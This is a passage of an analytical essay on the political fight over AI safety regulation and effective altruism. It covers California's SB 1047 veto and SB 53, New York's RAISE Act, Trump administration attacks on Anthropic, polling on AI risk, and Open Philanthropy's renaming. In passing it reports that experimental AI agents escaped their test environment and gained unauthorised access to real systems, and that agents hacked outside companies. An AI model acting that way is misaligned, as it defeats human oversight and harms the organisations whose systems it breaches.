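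The most serious objection concerned open models, which anyone can download and change. A developer cannot recall the downloaded copies or control what people do with them. The R Street Institute said the bill amounted to "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Wiener maintained that the shutdown rule covered only models within the developer's control, but Andreessen Horowitz disputed his reading. Even on Wiener's reading, a developer that expected to be held responsible for serious harm would have had a reason to keep its best models closed. For people who fear catastrophic misuse, that is partly the purpose of such a law, so clearer drafting alone would not have settled the dispute.

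Other opponents and supporters are hard to sort by their ties. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies closest to Open Philanthropy, were therefore on opposite sides. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime.

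### The Democrats in Congress

Newsom could dismiss opposition from Andreessen Horowitz, which had a stake in the outcome, more easily than opposition from members of his own party. On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored harms such as discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that the tests the bill relied on barely existed yet. She told Wiener she was confident of his good intentions and did not mention his sponsors.

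Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare intervention in state politics. After the Assembly amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to its speaker, Robert Rivas, that the changes were great improvements but not enough. They liked the protections for whistleblowers and the plan for a public computing cluster. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed".

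These opinions were less independent than they looked. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely describes how Pelosi cited the other members of Congress and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members. Lovely argues that some of the claims they passed on were false. For example, the members had called certain official guidance non-existent, but Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said that it did exist and that the bill did not require developers to follow it.

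If the ties had an indirect effect, it was most likely through Lofgren. She had signed the House Science Committee's 2023 letter to NIST, and she and Eshoo repeated two of its complaints, that evidence was lacking and that basic definitions were disputed. They also said they had relied heavily on the committee's Democratic staff. If RAND's funding had worried the committee's members and staff, as Politico's sources claimed, distrust of the network may have made them more willing to reject a bill that came out of it. But Lofgren had also supported extra money for the US AI Safety Institute, which focused mainly on the same risks, so she was evidently willing to work with the field. She said governments should develop the tests first and write binding rules afterwards.

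Politico reported speculation at the time that Pelosi opposed the bill because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition "has nothing to do with elections".

### The votes and the polls

If the attack on Hendrycks had turned legislators against the bill, the effect should show in the votes. The state Senate first passed SB 1047 in May, 32–1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. After the Gray Swan story, the final votes were 48–16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30–9 in the Senate the next day, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave an earlier Assembly count of 41–9, a bare majority of the 80-seat house.

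Eight more senators therefore voted no in August than in May. SB 53 lost support in much the same way a year later, without any comparable story about a sponsor. It passed the Senate 37–0 in May 2025 and 29–8 that September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. AI bills seem to gain opponents as industry groups organise, so the extra no votes on SB 1047 are weak evidence that the attack worked.

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists Rivas, the speaker, among those who voted for the bill, nine days after Lofgren and Eshoo asked him to stop it. Devon Mathis, one of the Republicans who voted yes, said it was time Big Tech played by "some kind of a rule". But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, and the bill was six votes short of that in the Assembly.

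Polls did little to settle whether Californians supported the bill, because groups with a position on it commissioned them. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found clear majorities in support, while a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found more opponents than supporters. Each side accused the other of slanted wording. Most voters knew little about SB 1047, so their answers would have depended heavily on whether the question described it as, for example, testing AI for dangers or fining start-ups.

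### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) made two main objections. The first was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and so could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The second was that regulation should be based on evidence of what AI systems could do. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener on the need to act before a catastrophe. The message does not mention effective altruism, the Center for AI Safety or any other sponsor.

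A governor who distrusted a sponsor would probably not say so in a formal message, so this silence is only moderate evidence. There is also good reason to doubt that Newsom's first objection was decisive, because SB 53, which he signed, also applies only to models above 10²⁶ operations and reserves its strictest duties for companies with annual revenue over $500 million. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, acknowledged that such a threshold might miss some powerful models.

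Industry pressure is a more plausible unstated reason for the veto than the sponsors' ties. In his veto message, straight after summarising the bill, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, described the campaign against the bill by Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as a "winning crusade". Large companies, investors, the state's main business lobby and senior Democrats in Congress had all asked for a veto, so Newsom had political reasons not to sign the bill apart from any concern about effective altruism.

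### Why SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on regulating the most advanced models. Fei-Fei Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics, was one of the group's three leaders. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on its advice.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
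| Main duty | Take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million |
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security California Action |

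The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which had sponsored SB 1047, was not a sponsor of SB 53. Longterm Wiki's *Secure AI Project* names the founder of its replacement as Nick Beckstead, who had run the FTX Future Fund. That was a more direct link to Bankman-Fried than the Center for AI Safety's grant, yet SB 53 still became law. Its passage is therefore hard to attribute to the field replacing its most controversial member with a less controversial one.

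The difference in the bills' content explains much more. SB 1047 would have let the state punish a developer for taking too little care. SB 53 mostly makes developers publish what they already do, and *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented it as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Wiener also kept making concessions to opponents, dropping a plan for audits starting in 2030 and reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million. Some trade groups still opposed the bill, but the California Chamber of Commerce, which had said no amount of fine-tuning could fix SB 1047, said it would drop its opposition to SB 53 if Wiener made further changes.

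New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after securing changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It is still stricter in places, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. In both states, the governor accepted rules on catastrophic risk once they were mainly about disclosure and the fines were small.

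Circumstances had changed too. President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which gave states a reason to act, and Congress had rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which left them free to do so. Newsom could say that SB 53 came from his own experts. The fight over SB 1047 may also have helped, since Senator Scott Wiener's office said it had forced the leading AI companies to be specific about their safety measures. These changes probably made it easier for Newsom to sign an AI safety bill, but they would not have made SB 1047's audits and larger penalties acceptable to the companies that had fought them.

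## Did attacks on effective altruism change public opinion on AI risk?

In 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name. Polls taken during and after the main burst of attacks found most Americans worried about AI. The attacks may still have reduced that worry, since alarming news about AI was probably increasing it at the same time. They seem to have had more effect within the Republican Party and on Anthropic than on the public.

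### How the charge reached the White House

In 2023 the people accusing effective altruists of taking over AI policy were mostly investors, academics and unnamed policy staff. Two years later a venture capitalist, David Sacks, was President Trump's "AI czar". On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Marc Andreessen had allowed that some people who feared AI were sincere "Baptists", but Sacks put Anthropic with the bootleggers, who support regulation because they profit from it.

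The underlying dispute was over state AI laws, which the administration wanted to block. Governor Newsom had signed one, SB 53, two weeks earlier with Anthropic's endorsement. By that December, Congress had twice refused to block such laws, according to Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025). Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which was an exaggeration, since state legislators wrote SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and Anthropic did not sponsor SB 53. Anthropic's Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, the former OpenAI director, also defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

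In November Sacks widened his attack from one company to the whole movement. He claimed that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, had manufactured public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has traced the money behind hundreds of groups that want strict AI rules. But Bankman-Fried's fund had collapsed three years earlier, and the total amount of grants does not show whether they changed people's minds.

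The harshest criticism came from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 27 February 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic. In a statement reproduced in a forum post, *Department of War*, he accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and mocked its "defective altruism". He had told Anthropic to accept the military's terms by that Friday or lose $200 million, according to *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026). He wanted to use its models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not agree to mass surveillance of Americans or to fully autonomous weapons. A company with no links to effective altruism could have refused on the same grounds.

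Hegseth then ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, gave a more ideological reason, saying that Anthropic's models "pollute" the supply chain because they have a "different policy preference" built in. He pointed to the constitution that Anthropic uses to shape the models' behaviour (The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*).

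The attacks of September 2026 arose from a third dispute, over how fast to develop AI. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all called for a slower pace after AI agents hacked outside companies. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, and his administration argued that the AI safety worldview would let China get ahead. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The post was one of a series of official memes described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

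Nolan and Forlini quote Hegseth's remark alongside the September ones, which makes it look like part of the same campaign, but he made it almost seven months earlier and it was about military contracts. The label also fitted the September dispute poorly, because Altman wanted a slowdown too, and two directors with close ties to effective altruism had voted to dismiss him in 2023.

Later that month, a memo by a Trump political adviser circulated inside the White House, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The memo claimed that effective altruism put "shrimp over families" and "foreigners over citizens". It named Amodei as a builder of the movement and called his family's links to it "the Anthropic knot", referring to his sister Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky. The marriage had been public for years, and Amodei has said he is not an effective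 altruist. The memo also mentioned Bankman-Fried but did not connect him to its other complaints.

### The campaign groups

Well-funded private groups were making similar arguments. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, started in August 2025 with $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose others. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists its backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. The network's leaders said a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and that they would be the "counterforce".

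Funding figures suggest that the opposition to AI safety groups was larger, at least in elections. Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025. Its main rival, Public First, was announced later and hoped to raise at least $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million toward that goal. These figures come from reports collected in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. They exclude research grants and fellowships, on which Moskovitz's foundation had spent heavily for years, so "vast" is easier to defend as a description of think tanks than of campaign funds.

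Leading the Future also runs Build American AI, which launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Its director, Nathan Leamer, told the New York Post that people pushing "AI doomerism" had "zero regard" for the danger of falling behind in the global AI race. Many of those people lobby to keep advanced chips from China, which is hard to reconcile with his claim.

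The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a report on the donors to AI safety. The group shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. According to the New York Post's summary of the report, a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and given more than $611 million to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. The Post added that 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats.

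The $5.9 billion cannot be a total for AI safety, because it is about 18 times what Campos and Schiff counted in Open Philanthropy grants on extreme AI risks by 2023. Much of the foundation's money went to other causes. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) mentions a malaria vaccine trial and campaigns to build more housing. The 99.8% describes candidates, while the $611 million also includes organisations, so the two figures don't show how much money Democrats received.

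In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which describes a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. On 21 July OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems. A week later 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

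Wang gives good evidence that people with ties to effective altruism helped with the letter, but the letter disclosed both nonprofits' support. His evidence that the crisis was planned is poor. He points to Guidelight's Page Hedley, a former director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but Hedley worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, more than a year after FTX went bankrupt. Wang also says that two congressmen who introduced AI bills on 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte, took donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving money directly to candidates, so the contributor rankings he cites add up gifts from employees and political committees. In his press release, Lieu gave the agents' escape as his reason for acting. The field had spent years building a network that could respond within a week, so a fast response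 doesn't mean the network planned the crisis.

### What the polls asked

The best-known figure comes from a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought this almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Public First, a London firm separate from the Anthropic-funded group of the same name, conducted the poll.

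Other surveys asked quite different questions. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, gave people examples of weapons and blackmail before they answered. Yahoo and YouGov asked about several possible futures (Android Central), and NBC News asked about drawbacks and benefits (The Washington Times, 2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) asked about extinction and voters' priorities. The two most recent polls in the table are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

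| Poll | Date | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress | September 2025 | 2,000 adults | Could people use AI dangerously in the next few years? | 63% yes |
| Yahoo | October 2025 | US adults | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| NBC News | February–March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's benefits outweigh its costs? | 57% no, 34% yes |
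| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast |

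Apparent fear of humanity's destruction halved between October 2025 and June 2026, then more than doubled by September. Differences in wording and sampling are a far more likely explanation than real changes in opinion. A "moderate risk" can be well below 50%, and someone can be concerned about an event they think improbable.

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Politico's poll found 48% in favour of pausing development and 31% in favour of continuing. Quinnipiac offered more options, and only 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted a slower pace but not a halt. Support for safety rules depends less on how the question is asked. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that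 slowed them down.

Concern was already high in 2023, when 76% of voters in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac's figure three years later was close to that, at 73%. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults about extinction within 10 and 50 years, but most later polls set no deadline, so they cannot be compared directly with it.

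### Why rising concern does not show that the attacks failed

Nolan and Forlini write that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cite the Politico poll, but the poll is weak evidence even of growth. The interviews ran from 13 to 15 September, and the department's slogan appeared early that week, so many people probably answered before they could have seen it. The poll also has no earlier result on the same question for comparison.

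The attacks could have reduced concern about AI risk even if polls showed a clear rise, because other news could have increased it more. In a hypothetical example, 55% of people saw a serious risk before September, news of escaped agents added 12 points, and the attacks took away 4. Polls would then show 63%, a rise of 8 points. Plenty of real news could have raised concern in this way. In the week before the attacks, staff at AI companies, US lawmakers and the European Union had all called for limits, as Constantin described in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026).

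Repeated poll questions are more useful. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% said it would do more harm, little changed from March, so neither the hacking nor the attacks seems to have had a large net effect on answers to that question. Opinion about extinction might have moved differently. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that asked panels of about 1,300 adults the same core questions in two waves. The second wave ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed their incident, so it would make a good baseline for a later survey.

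An experiment could separate the effect of the attacks from that of the news. Researchers would show the department's slogan, or the memo's claims about shrimp and foreigners, to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone about AI risk and regulation. Hoes and Gilardi used this design to test headlines about extinction, but nobody seems to have published such a test of the attacks on effective altruism.

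An experiment would probably find only a small effect on the general public, for two reasons. First, hardly anyone knew what effective altruism was. A hostile label works best when people already dislike the thing it names, so officials had to explain the movement to most voters before they could use it to discredit anyone. Second, most of the public's worries about AI did not depend on trust in the movement. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and a Minnesota truck driver told the AP that he feared for his own job. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

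Politico's pollster also came close to testing Sacks's charge of fear-mongering by asking whether AI leaders who warned that AI could kill humanity believed what they said. About half of respondents thought the warnings were sincere, and 26% thought they were marketing. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in those leaders, so people were not simply deferring to the companies.

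### Republican and Democratic voters

The attacks may have widened the gap between the parties without lowering concern overall. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could threaten humanity's existence. In September 2026, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters told Politico's pollster that the risk was at least moderate. On a more demanding question, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a larger gap, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

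The gap between the parties within a poll is easier to compare than overall levels, because both parties answer the same question. Still, Trump is a more plausible cause of the partisan divide than the attacks on effective altruism, because he was telling his supporters that the whole danger was a hoax, and they did not need to have heard of the movement to believe him. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei instead blames some of the "least sensible voices" of 2023 and 2024, whose language reminded people of religion or science fiction, and says it was clear even then that the issue would become polarised. But he has an interest in separating Anthropic from those voices, and the 2023 poll suggests that they had not yet divided voters by party.

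### Elections

Jain's poll helps explain why the label was unlikely to decide many votes. Although 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. A total of 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

Leading the Future, a $100 million industry fund, chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, as its first target. Bores was running in a crowded Democratic primary for Congress and was not close to the lead. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, being targeted gave his campaign a boost. This was an impression from November 2025, long before anyone voted, but it is believable because the attack let Bores present himself as someone the AI industry feared. Carrick Flynn had the opposite problem in Oregon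 in 2022, when the outside money was on his side. Democratic primary voters may dislike a rich donor more than they care which side of the AI argument the donor is on.

Such groups can influence politicians without changing voters' opinions about AI. Leading the Future hopes to copy Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund, which spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary. Porter lost, and a legislator who remembers that may avoid writing an AI bill, even one that polls well.

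### Activists and officials

Republicans came to use the label "effective altruist" to judge loyalty to the party, though it was an unreliable guide. Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley were already warning about AI's risks to children and jobs. More than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including Bannon, later signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Effective altruists had been part of the early history of Humans First, the group behind the letter, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that this led some Trump allies to ask whether the group was a front for wealthy donors. These ties gave opponents a way to attack a conservative campaign, but they didn't stop prominent conservatives from signing. Some Democrats used the label too. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo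 that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

The clearest damage was to Anthropic's access to the president. Curi and Caputo report that White House officials advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird". They also found that people around Trump saw Anthropic as full of Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians", so effective altruism was only one of several things they disliked. Officials might have advised against the meeting even if Amodei had no ties to effective altruism.

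Officials also changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the effective altruism label. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech in Paris. About a year later, a new frontier model led officials to reconsider AI safety, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic, so the account warrants some caution. If it is right, the model's capabilities persuaded people in the administration whom AI safety advocates had failed to reach, though some of their colleagues were attacking effective altruism again within months.

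## Did distancing, renaming and disclosure reduce the damage?

People in the AI safety field responded to the attacks partly by loosening their ties to effective altruism and its donors, or by making those ties less conspicuous. Some stopped using the movement's name, its largest funder took a new name, and Dustin Moskovitz gave up his personal stake in Anthropic. Critics still wrote about the ties, and when someone played down a tie that anyone could look up, critics could also write about the attempt to play it down.

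### Anthropic's leaders and the label

In January 2025 Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy and the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, without announcing it. Fortune (2025) reported the hire in February, after Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile, and wrote that Anthropic had "quietly" taken him on to help with its safety strategy. Companies don't usually announce individual hires, but this one was unusual because Karnofsky was married to the company's president.

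Soon afterwards Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism. She said she was "not the expert" on it, did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization".

Many effective altruists found this absurd. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell the 67th. Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, three of the movement's largest funders, had all invested early in Anthropic. Critics also quoted Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding page, which said the couple were "both excited about effective altruism" and asked for donations to charities instead of gifts.

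People can stop identifying with a movement, so that part of her answer may well have been true. But the rest of her answer was a problem, because it suggested that she barely knew a movement her husband had helped to build. One Anthropic employee, who identifies as an effective altruist, called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" and thought the quotes were misleading on their own. The employee added that it is hard to satisfy a journalist who is looking for damning remarks.

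There is a decent argument for some distance between Anthropic and effective altruism. Effective altruists had celebrated Bankman-Fried and then shared his disgrace, and they might welcome that distance if Anthropic ever had a scandal of its own. But it only requires that neither speak for the other. In a later profile, Daniela Amodei compared herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without having a political affiliation. This was a much better answer because it fit what was already widely known.

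Neither answer stopped the memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 from using her marriage as evidence against Anthropic. The memo would presumably have done so whatever she had told Wired, so her first answer hurt her credibility somewhat and gained her very little.

Many less prominent people had also dropped the label, as the community survey after FTX's collapse showed, and some call themselves "EA-adjacent". A contributor to *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, a discussion on the movement's forum, compared admitting you are an effective altruist to telling someone who has only met Mormons that you are a Christian. The listener will assume the wrong things, and there may be no time to explain. Dropping the label is sensible for one person, but if most ordinary members do it, outsiders are left to judge effective altruism by Bankman-Fried.

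### New names

In December 2023 Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of engineered systems at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, told Politico, for *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, that he no longer wanted to call himself "AI safety" because "it's a tainted word now". He preferred "systems safety". Dobbe had first met effective altruists as a student at Berkeley and thought billionaires' money had helped the movement's ideas spread there. He singled out Open Philanthropy's support for the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which began with $5.5 million in 2016 and later grew by $11 million.

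Dobbe was a critic of the movement who didn't want to be mistaken for a member, so he was not hiding a tie. His case is evidence of damage that can't be measured by looking at grants and appointments. An engineer with relevant expertise, who might have been a useful ally, preferred not to share a name with the field. It is not known how many others did the same.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the main reason was that it now worked with many donors, while outsiders still thought of it as the staff of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. People also confused it with better-known organisations. "Open" fitted less well than when the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a "radical transparency" that had not scaled.

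The post does not mention effective altruism, FTX or bad publicity, but the omission proves little because a communications director wrote it. The stated reason has independent support from the Chronicle of Philanthropy, which reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on the foundation's recommendation, mostly for global health. The new name was probably not a response to David Sacks's attack on Moskovitz's "Doomer Industrial Complex" the same month, because the foundation's leaders had decided to look for one in February. They may still have had earlier criticism in mind.

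Renaming Open Philanthropy as Coefficient Giving did almost nothing to shield it from criticism. By May 2026 the Bull Moose Project had put Coefficient Giving at the centre of the $5.9 billion donor network it described. That April, a Washington Examiner article about Ben Buchanan's White House job explained the rebrand in one sentence. The foundation had announced the change publicly and kept the same mission and main donors, so its link to the old name was never hidden.

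A change to the foundation's website may matter more in the long run. Each programme is now a fund with its own page of selected grants, instead of sharing one central database. This probably makes it harder for a reporter to add up everything the foundation has given to one cause. The pages name only donors who agree to be named, so as more donors join, the public may know less about whose money is behind a grant. Critics made the same complaint in 2023, when they could not trace all of Horizon's funding.

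### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. The transfer made his earlier promise to give away any returns hard to take back, and it is good evidence against the claim that he funds AI policy to make himself richer.

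Putting Moskovitz's Anthropic shares in a charity only weakly answers the worry that his giving depends on the company's success. If the charity held $500 million of shares and a new law cut their value by a fifth, it would have $100 million less to give away. People hoping for its grants would then have a reason to dislike the law, even though Moskovitz himself would lose nothing. Selling the shares and investing the money elsewhere would have removed that interest too. Dan Hendrycks went further in 2024 when he gave up his whole stake in Gray Swan.

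The problem will outlast Moskovitz's shares, because all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. One proposed remedy is a firewall between donors who hold Anthropic shares and the staff who choose grants. It could stop a donor from vetoing a grant, but the staff would still know where the money came from.

The transfer of the interest in 2025 also came too late for the Washington Examiner's story about Buchanan, which concerned 2021 and 2022 and mentioned the transfer only near the end.

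### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and would not take on new causes for the time being. It did not publish a full list. People familiar with the grants said the areas included research on the moral status of digital minds and work on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Some organisations in the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism, also lost support.

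The official reason was limited capacity. Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation in the online argument that followed. He called "PR risk" too narrow a description, because each controversial grant also caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than money. He did not want to find out that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. So he was partly concerned about reputation, but he also wanted to be able to stand behind whatever he funded.

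Moskovitz had also learned that intermediaries gave him little protection. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, and people in the city blamed Moskovitz for backing Boudin, whom he had not voted for. Having FTX as a second big donor had not helped either, because outsiders assumed Moskovitz shared Bankman-Fried's worldview.

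If the aim was to reduce bad publicity about AI, the cuts were badly targeted. One participant pointed out that the press had mostly attacked work on existential risk and the influence of billionaires, and that Good Ventures was going to keep funding existential risk work with a billionaire's money. Moskovitz agreed that the negative attention would continue and said he came from the "less is less" school of PR.

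He also decided to explain less. When people asked for details of particular decisions, he answered that additional information became "additional attack surface area", and he was mainly thinking of attacks by effective altruists. His frustration is understandable, since he had spent a long time answering them. But the organisations that depended on him needed to know what he would no longer fund, and without explanations they had to guess.

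Politics was one area where people seeking grants had to guess what Good Ventures would fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, wrote on the forum as lukeprog that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He did not say which kinds or why. He added that his team recommended such projects to other donors and that millions of dollars were available, but there were too few promising projects. A critic replied that founders had less reason to start conservative projects if the biggest funder might refuse them, which would itself cause a shortage.

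Both could be right. Either way, the field had few conservative organisations of its own when it faced a Republican president and Congress in 2025. That October, Good Ventures said it was open to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, as well as to work on digital minds.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, one of the field's few groups that openly lobbied Congress for binding rules, ran out of money in 2025 and later closed. In a May appeal, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that it had about $150,000 left and needed at least $133,000 a month. Donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call in 2024, but in 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half, and Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others turned it down.

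Green-Lowe said the group's reputation among funders had "quietly plummeted", though none had given him a specific criticism. Some funders preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that the group was a poor use of money.

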